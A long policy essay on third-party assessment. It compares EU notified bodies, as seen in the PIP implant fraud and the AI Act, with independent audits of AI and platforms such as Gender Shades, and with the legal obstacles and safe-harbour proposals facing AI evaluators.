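French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates, PIP went into liquidation within weeks, and the French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The Spanish news agency EFE reported that tens of thousands of people had received the implants, and that the CE mark had given PIP access to markets in more than 60 countries.

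TÜV Rheinland replied in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP had deceived everyone, including the health authorities, and that the law required a notified body to verify the manufacturer's procedures rather than test finished implants. The criminal courts had agreed that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud. The company also argued in court that the reported rupture rate for PIP's implants, around 0.04 per cent, had been in line with other makers' until late 2009. This defence has some merit, since an inspector who checks documents will sometimes be fooled by a client who falsifies them, but PIP had not falsified the purchase records that revealed the fraud.

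### Whom a certificate protects

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification served to meet the conditions for selling a device and was not meant to protect patients. It also feared that adding patients to the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland would extend the inspector's liability indefinitely, much as Cardozo had feared for accountants.

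When the case reached the Bundesgerichtshof, it asked the EU court in Luxembourg what European law required. The EU court disagreed with the appeal court about the purpose of certification. It held that a notified body takes part in the procedure to protect the people who end up with the device, but that this did not give patients a right to damages under EU law. The directive contained no rule on the liability of notified bodies, and the requirement that they carry insurance was not enough to create one. Each country's own law would decide whether a patient could claim damages.

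The court held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It did have to stay alert, and if it found evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps. The weakness of this rule is that the duty depends on evidence, so an inspector who opens fewer files is less likely to find a reason to investigate.

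DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported that the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June, finding that nothing had put TÜV Rheinland on notice. Three years later, a health insurer that had paid for 26 women's operations got further. The Bundesgerichtshof held that PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland simply to gain access to the market, so the contract did not protect patients. However, the German statute behind the certification procedure did protect them, and a negligent notified body could be liable for breaching it. The judges sent the case back to the appeal court. The paying client could not waive this duty to patients, but German patients have so far won no compensation through it. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour.

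French courts took longer and reached the opposite result. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the judgment, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that the company had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The gap between the gel PIP had bought and the implants it had made was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit, or asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered, would have uncovered the fraud.

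The German and French courts applied the same directive but started from different facts. In the German proceedings, TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. In the French proceedings, its auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among the first steps of a surveillance audit. If they had looked at the purchasing records, it would be hard to argue that they could not have seen what was in them.

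A second French ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerns how the auditors behaved towards their client. They had noted large, recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation, incident monitoring and complaint handling, but they played these down in their reports, recommended that PIP keep its certification, and grew steadily closer to the company. The court also allowed claims from women outside the EU, since they too had trusted the CE mark.

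The French judges did send parts of the cases back, partly because one appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspectors' visit, the Toulon court made its first final awards, EFE reported. It granted 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each.

Under the directive, the notified body gave its assessment reports to the manufacturer. A surgeon choosing between brands could not read what the auditors had written about complaints and sterilisation at PIP. Publishing the reports might have prompted questions earlier, though reports that played down the auditors' findings would probably have reassured most readers.

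### A stricter law and a long queue

In 2013, before the courts had finished, the Commission responded by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced the old directive and took effect in May 2021, made such visits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests of samples from the production line or the market. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

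The regulation also requires experts from the Commission and other member states to join the national authority in assessing each body that applies, which makes it harder for a single lenient government to open the whole market. All existing bodies had to apply again.

Its rules on publication go well beyond those in the old directive. Makers of implants and other devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance that the notified body has checked. Notified bodies must enter every certificate they issue, refuse, suspend or withdraw in a European database, and the public may read those entries. If a maker withdraws its application before the body decides, the body must tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a maker whose assessment is going badly to switch bodies unnoticed. But the database was years late, and its section on certificates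 became compulsory only in May 2026.

Stricter designation rules left too few bodies to handle the work. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, because otherwise some would have disappeared from hospitals. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to these bodies, reports a queue of more than 15,000 applications before 51 active bodies. It also cites a Commission survey in which 71 per cent of bodies said a product certificate takes more than 13 months. Binding time limits start in February 2027.

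The Commission has since proposed to loosen the rules. In July 2026 the notified bodies protested in an open letter, summarised in *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies. They warned that the reform would largely abolish unannounced production checks and that authorities would often discover faults only after a suspicion arose or someone came to harm. The bodies earn money from these checks, and TÜV-Verband complained in the release that their economic basis was at risk. The warning still deserves attention, because TÜV Rheinland more or less waited for a suspicion at PIP.

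### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Their makers, whom the Act calls providers, must manage risks, document the system, control the quality of training data and arrange human oversight, among other things. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines conformity assessment as the process of showing that a high-risk system meets these requirements. Article 6 determines which systems count as high-risk, and Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

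| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition or emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
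| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products that already need outside assessment | Normally the notified body that the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas of use, and biometrics is the only one where a notified body may have a role. A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants or scoring borrowers will assess its own product. Makers of face recognition can also avoid outside assessment by following the standards in full, so notified bodies will assess fewer systems as the standards become more complete. The Commission may later extend compulsory outside assessment to the other seven areas. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a private notified body.

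When AI is part of a regulated product, the body that already inspects the product also checks the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission to exempt products from some of those requirements where the law covering the product already gives equal or better protection. Most of the Act does not apply directly to a further group of products, including cars and aircraft, and the authorities that approve these vehicles will apply their own rules.

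None of this covers general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra as such, which fall under separate rules that the Commission's AI Office enforces.

### Independence and access

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may take part in designing, developing, marketing or using the systems they assess, and they may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body must carry liability insurance and remains fully responsible for work it subcontracts.

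A state authority supervises each body and can restrict or cancel its designation. Under Article 37, the Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts, and can suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the member state does nothing.

The Act gives assessors better access than most AI evaluators have negotiated. Under Annex VII, the notified body sees the provider's technical file and has full access to its training, validation and test data. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body can demand more evidence or run its own. If every other reasonable method has failed, it can ask for access to the model itself, including its parameters. It can also withhold the certificate until it has seen enough evidence, whereas SecureBio had to work to OpenAI's release date.

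However, the Act does not apply the lesson of PIP. Annex VII provides for periodic audits after certification but does not mention unannounced ones. PIP hid drums of silicone from its auditors, and an AI company could similarly show auditors a different version of a model from the one it sells, or have its monitoring team do more than usual during the week of the audit.

### Who learns of a refusal

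When a notified body refuses to certify a system, it must give the provider its reasons. Under Article 44, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw an existing certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time. The provider can appeal.

Article 45 requires a notified body to inform its national notifying authority of every certificate that it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. The body must tell other notified bodies about the negative decisions, and about positive ones if they ask. It does not have to tell customers, journalists or the people whom the system judges. There is also no equivalent of the medical device rule on withdrawn applications. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body at the same time, but if it expects a refusal, it can withdraw and then apply elsewhere.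 This is similar to the silent exit that AI developers can negotiate by contract.

A notified body's staff are bound by professional secrecy, except towards the authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act also protects trade secrets and source code, except in the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest. A notified body that went public about a dangerous product might try to rely on this exception, but at considerable legal risk, because the exception creates no duty or clear right to publish.

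Article 71 requires the Commission to maintain a public database, and most providers of Annex III systems must register there before putting a system on the market. Each entry will show who made the system, what it is for, roughly what data it uses, whether it is still on sale, and the provider's declaration of conformity. If a notified body was involved, the entry will also include its name, a copy of the certificate and the expiry date. It will not include the assessment report, the test results or any sign that another body had refused the product. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. AI in medical devices goes into the separate medical database, which has more generous disclosure rules.

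### The postponement

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed both dates. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and mainly delayed the high-risk rules without changing their core.

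When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it blamed a lack of harmonised standards and slow progress in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. A maker of biometric systems cannot assess its own products without harmonised standards or common specifications, so if no bodies have been designated either, it has no way to complete the assessment.

Member states have been able to designate bodies since August 2025. The German regulator's page, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, explains that an organisation must pass national checks before it can be notified, and that only notified bodies may carry out these assessments under the Act. Cyprus gave its communications commissioner the job of both designating bodies and policing the market, while Finland spread the tasks across several existing agencies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Medtech Insight's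 *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were late even in appointing the authorities that would designate bodies. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires a public, up-to-date list of every designated body and the activities it may carry out, which makes progress easy to follow.

### How far the comparison goes

European law gives notified bodies much that AI evaluators lack. A client cannot cancel a notified body's status, and a public authority checks the body's competence. Most importantly, a medical device company cannot sell its devices in Europe if it refuses to deal with any notified body, whereas an AI developer can leave an evaluation and still release its model. The PIP cases also suggest that a notified body may eventually have to answer in court to people who were not its clients, although only French courts have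 made TÜV Rheinland pay, and only after long proceedings.

Under the AI Act, the provider still chooses and pays its notified body. The Act's independence rules cover consultancy and shareholdings, but they cannot remove a body's incentive to be hired again. The breast implant maker PIP, for example, kept the same certifier for 13 years. Auditors in Gujarat, who were also chosen and paid by the firms they audited, often reported falsely. The EU could try random assignment and central payment for AI, since member states already license the bodies.

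A certificate also depends on agreement about what the product must do. Engineers know what a sound implant is made of, but nobody has yet written a comparably precise standard for the dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose model. Even a body with every legal power would therefore struggle to say what a pass meant.

Defenders of confidentiality give several reasons. Before launch, the provider must hand over data and possibly the model itself to a body that may assess a rival the next month. Companies would put less in their files if they expected them to be published. A first refusal may concern a missing document that the company supplies a week later, and publishing the refusal could do damage out of proportion to the fault. Details of how to fool a biometric system would help criminals. Above all, a binding refusal protects the public without publication, because the product stays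 off the market and the authorities know why.

That last argument carries weight for notified bodies, but much less for AI evaluators, whose findings do not stop a release. It depends on the body refusing when it should, which PIP's certifier did not do, and on someone in authority reading the reports. The worry that companies would put less in their files if the body published is harder to settle, because few outsiders can compare what companies write for bodies that publish and for bodies that do not. The US Supreme Court was not persuaded when auditors' clients raised the same fear about the tax authorities.

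The other reasons justify withholding source code, data and attack methods, but not the fact of a refusal. Medical device law already lets patients learn that a notified body refused or withdrew a certificate without showing them the manufacturer's design file. Under the AI Act, written seven years later, only the authorities and the other notified bodies learn of a refusal.

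## Testing without permission, 2016 to 2023

In the late 2010s, few laws required anyone to check face-analysis software, job sites or social media feeds for bias, and companies seldom invited outsiders to do so. Some academics and nonprofits tested these products anyway, using the same access as ordinary customers, and needed nobody's approval to publish. In the best-known case, the companies reduced the bias within months. The testers also risked lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of their accounts.

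### The faces of 1,270 politicians

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed whether a face in a photograph was male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether it worked equally well for everyone. The standard collections of test photographs were poorly suited to this, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin.

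Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all of which had elected many women. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin from type I, the lightest, to type VI. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, using the companies' interfaces for app developers.

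The products classified between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of all the faces correctly, and a company could have published such a figure to show that its software was ready for use. But Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent. No product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

Many of the African portraits were of poorer quality than the Nordic ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were in classifying darker-skinned women. They didn't blame skin colour alone, because the women's facial shape or style of dress might also have been rare in the photographs used to train the software.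 They couldn't check this because the companies did not disclose their training data.

Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time. An accountant employed by Microsoft could not audit the company, but employment matters less for a test that others can repeat, and the published paper contained enough detail for them to do so.

### Named and unnamed companies

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and told them when the results would become public. *The New York Times* reported the findings and named the companies on 9 February 2018. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

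| Company | Named in the first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the draft, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. Each system improved most for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the first study. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the study very likely contributed to the changes.

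It is much less certain how much of the improvement the first study caused. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose them at random, but added Amazon because police were using its face-recognition software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos therefore knew about the problem but had not been named, and its error rate was still high, which suggests that being named made a difference. But Kairos was also far smaller than Microsoft or IBM and may have had less money for new data.

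The comparison also can't separate the effect of publication from that of the private warning before it. IBM's new version came out only two weeks after the newspaper story, so IBM had probably been working on it since it received the draft. But the draft came with a publication date, so the three companies could not keep the warning private, as they could with a confidential report that an evaluator needs permission to release.

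The second test also let the public check the companies' claims. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

### What later tests found

Amazon disputed the follow-up study in January 2019, objecting that the researchers had tested an old version of its software and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a particular person, which is what police wanted the software for. The tasks do differ, but that did not show that Amazon's recognition software was fair. Later that year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10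 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A company that had fixed its gender classifier might therefore still sell recognition software with a similar bias.

Other researchers confirmed the gap and argued about its cause. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of earlier tests of algorithms, cites a study of five commercial image-tagging products that also did worse on people with dark skin. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that hair length did not explain the gap and suggested that differences in lip, eye and cheek structure did. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), a study by Muthukumar concluded that skin type had only a minimal effect on the software's decisions. If that is right, the companies could not solve the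 problem simply by correcting for darker skin.

*Saving Face* (2020) compared several products again, including one from Clarifai, whose gender classifier had never been publicly tested. Clarifai's results were notably more unequal than its competitors'. This fits the view that companies fix problems that outsiders publicly measure, though one untested company is weak evidence.

Publicity also had unwelcome effects. To make its software fairer, IBM assembled a large set of face photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. Raji and Buolamwini later acknowledged that companies might improve their results for the groups and tasks in a published test and neglect others.

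In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its feature that guessed a person's gender. The protests influenced the 2020 decisions more than any one study did, but campaigners, shareholders and members of Congress had already been citing *Gender Shades* for two years.

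### Breaking a website's rules

Buolamwini and Gebru took little legal risk, because they used the products much as a developer would. Many other questions are impossible to study that way. To find out whether a job site favours men, for example, a researcher may need to invent two candidates who differ only in gender. Most sites forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. These terms are a contract, so the company can close the researcher's account or sue.

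Breaking the terms might also have been a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. For many years American courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access.

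Copyright law adds another risk. Since 1998, section 1201 of the US copyright code has banned people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, even if they copy nothing. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one has covered good-faith security research since 2016. That exemption is for finding security flaws, so a researcher who bypassed a lock to look for racial bias could not safely rely on it.

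In 2016 Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and several other researchers sued the US government, arguing that the threat of prosecution for a planned experiment violated their right to free speech. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, the researchers intended to give false information to job sites, against the sites' terms, to test for discrimination by race and gender. In a preliminary decision, the court (2018) allowed one of their claims to go ahead.

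In March 2020, almost four years after the suit began, the court dismissed the case as moot. It decided that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the Act, so the researchers did not risk prosecution and the judge didn't need to rule on free speech. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the researchers got what they wanted even though they lost their suit. But the law firm ZwillGen noted in *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) that the decision did not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, and the consultancy DisputeSoft noted that website owners could still sue.

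The Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use only for his work. The justices ruled six to three that this did not break the Act. People exceed their authorised access if they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not if they are allowed to see the information and use it for a forbidden purpose.

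However, the Court left open whether a written rule can close off part of a computer, or only a technical barrier such as a password. A researcher with a fake account could still face the argument that a written rule barred their access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, wrote in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the decision had "not fully dispelled the fears of independent researchers".

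Auditors' remaining fears were mostly about contracts. In April 2022 a federal appeals court found that hiQ Labs, which collected public LinkedIn profiles automatically, had probably not broken the hacking law. Later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

### Facebook and the volunteers

Outsiders can't see a personalised social media feed without the help of the people who receive it. Two projects therefore asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded part of what a platform showed them, and Facebook objected to both.

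Researchers at New York University, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which thousands of volunteers sent in the political adverts they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why it showed them each one. Facebook's public archive of political adverts left out much of the information on how advertisers had targeted them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop, because its terms banned automated data collection. They refused. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts, which also cut off their access to its official tools for researchers and interrupted their work on vaccine misinformation.

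Facebook had some reason to be careful. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz had gathered data on up to 87 million users, and Facebook had paid a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2019. The company argued that the extension also collected information about people who had not consented, and that its settlement with the FTC obliged it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Two days after the ban, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, wrote to Facebook that its account of the settlement was inaccurate and that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook did not restore the accounts in response.

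AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ran the other project on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. About 1,500 volunteers took part. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch reported that posts with pictures of women in underwear or swimwear were 54 per cent more likely to appear in volunteers' feeds than their share of all posts would predict. Facebook called the research flawed. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and might break European data protection law, and raised the prospect of a "more formal engagement" if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project that July, deleted the data and made the dispute public in August. Facebook denied that it had planned to sue.

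Neither dispute reached a court. Facebook had lawyers and controlled the accounts, so it easily stopped one project and badly disrupted the other. AlgorithmWatch had not signed a confidentiality agreement, so it could at least tell the public why its project had ended.

### X sues its critics

In February 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, reported that Twitter could earn up to $19 million a year from adverts alongside ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company. CCDH had collected the accounts' posts with an automated tool, which Twitter's terms prohibited without consent. In July the company, by then called X, sued CCDH for breach of contract. Its other claims included one under the hacking law, over CCDH's alleged use of another organisation's login to a service that analyses tweets.

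X said it had lost at least tens of millions of dollars because advertisers had paused their spending. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) gives two main reasons why X could not recover its losses under the contract. First, contract law covers only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the agreement, and when CCDH opened its account in 2019, nobody could have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and bring back banned accounts. Second, the losses came from advertisers' reactions to the report, not from the data collection. X's lawyers conceded that they had claimed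 no losses that would have occurred if CCDH had collected the posts and then said nothing.

Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken the contract or whether the ban on automated collection was against public policy, because X had failed to show any recoverable loss. Such bans therefore remain in force, and a company that could show a direct cost, such as from overloaded servers, would have a stronger claim than X had. Someone who tests an AI model through a paid interface would seldom cause such a cost.

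CCDH also benefited from California's law against lawsuits meant to silence people on public issues, which lets a judge throw out a weak claim early and usually makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs. Some other American states have weaker laws of this kind or none, and California's does not apply to federal claims such as those under the hacking law.

Fortune (2024) reported that Breyer also barred X from filing an amended complaint. X appealed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. The court heard the appeal on 30 September 2026, more than three years after X first sued. One judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

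Even a failed lawsuit can do a small organisation a lot of harm. X has also sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in the United States, Ireland and Singapore after the group reported on adverts appearing beside neo-Nazi posts. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported that an appeals court had let the foreign cases continue, and that Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the dispute.

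### How software security dealt with the same problem

Security researchers faced these threats much earlier. In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe weaknesses in Boston's transit fare cards at a hackers' conference. The transit authority sued under the hacking law, and a judge barred the students from speaking. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. The organisers had already handed out the students' slides, so the order mostly drew more attention to the flaws.

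Researchers and software companies gradually settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately, the company has a fixed time to repair it, and the researcher then publishes whether or not the repair is finished. The CERT Coordination Center, a security body at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. The company can influence the timing and point out mistakes, but it cannot block publication. *Gender Shades* followed the same procedure, and the companies received an anonymous draft two months before publication.

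Many organisations published vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell researchers what they may test and how to report a flaw, and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. The US Defense Department adopted one in 2016, and in 2020 the federal government told its civilian agencies to do the same. Some companies also pay for reports, through schemes known as bug bounties. Twitter ran one for bias in 2021, offering prizes to people who could show that its image-cropping algorithm treated some groups unfairly. In 2024 a group of AI researchers published an open letter and a proposal asking developers for similar legal protection.

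A company's policy binds only that company, and prosecutors can still bring charges. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be testing for or correcting a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. The department also said prosecutors should not bring charges merely for breaching a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring sites. Sandvig and colleagues had asked for almost the same assurance in 2016.

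The department can change the policy at any time, and it gives defendants no rights that they can enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or foreign governments, and companies can still sue. It also covers only security flaws, which may not include faults such as a chatbot giving worse medical advice to women. Tests of AI systems are also harder to fit into this arrangement because a company can usually repair a software flaw by a deadline, whereas a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model without retraining it.

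### Contracts that forbid reviews

Some contracts let customers test a product but forbid them to publish the results. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compared the speed of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, complained to the head of the department and wanted DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred customers from publishing performance tests without its permission. Other database companies copied it, and such terms are now called DeWitt clauses.

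Companies have a plausible reason for these clauses. A database's speed depends heavily on how well the tester sets it up, so a careless or hostile tester can make almost any product look slow. AI developers make the same complaint about outside evaluations, sometimes with justification. But the clauses also suppress careful tests and leave buyers with the seller's figures. A company could instead answer a bad test by publishing a better one.

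Legal or commercial pressure has ended some DeWitt clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security software company Network Associates from using a clause that barred customers from publishing reviews without its consent. The state's attorney general had sued after the company used the clause to object to a magazine's unfavourable review of its firewall. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its clause during a public argument with its rival Snowflake about whose product was faster, and Snowflake soon dropped its clause too.

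In 2016 Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids clauses in a business's standard terms that penalise customers for bad reviews. The online shop KlearGear, for example, had demanded $3,500 from a Utah couple over a complaint posted on a review site. The Act protects reviews, "performance assessments" and similar analyses of a company's goods, services or conduct. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it.

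On its face, the Act should protect a researcher who opens an ordinary account with an AI company and publishes how well its model performs. But it covers only standard terms that a business imposes on an individual without a real chance to negotiate, so a company that buys a database licence probably gains nothing. It also covers only what people say about a product, so it does not excuse testing with fake accounts or automated collection. A business may still forbid customers to reveal its trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

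The Act does almost nothing to help invited evaluators. They have usually negotiated their agreements with the developer, and the developer can call much of what they learn confidential, such as how a model behaves before release or without its safety filters.

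## The safe harbour proposal of 2024 and what followed

By early 2024 the leading AI chatbots were open to the public, but their terms of use forbade many of the questions that safety researchers wanted to ask. Many software companies already offered security researchers a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue those who followed the company's disclosure rules. In March 2024 a group of 23 people, most of them academics, asked AI developers to make the same promise to people who tested for harmful or biased output, and to stop closing their accounts.

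### What seven companies allowed

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rules of seven companies. Each had a usage policy listing what customers may not do with its products. These policies exist to prevent harm, but testers often have to do what they prohibit. For example, a researcher has to ask a chatbot for help writing malware to find out whether it will comply. A customer who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service.

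| Company and product | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a request | Let users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | No | To some extent | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security research only, at the company's discretion | Yes | No | No |
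| Meta, Llama 2 | Security and privacy research only, at the company's discretion | No | No | No |
| Inflection, Pi | None | No | To some extent | Yes |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Permission for stress tests, but no legal promise | No | No | No |

The existing promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. They did not cover jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

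Researchers concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. They could download Llama 2 and test it on their own computers, so Meta could not stop them by closing their accounts. OpenAI's models were popular and capable, and the company often enforced its rules loosely.

Even so, Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders cannot check most of these cases. The exception is the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors. He and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses,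 which made it difficult to open a new account. Its terms warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Longpre and colleagues also described how fear of suspension affected research, based on informal discussions with other testers. Some waited for others to try a type of test first. Some chose milder subjects than those that worried them most, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. People also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its programme for researchers.

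This evidence is fairly weak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that they spoke only to people who had decided to do safety research, and so missed anyone whom the rules had put off entirely. That could make the problem look smaller than it was, but the people they spoke to had an interest in changing the rules, and nobody counted the abandoned projects. At a workshop that October, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of research the rules had deterred would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that campaigners did not have many.

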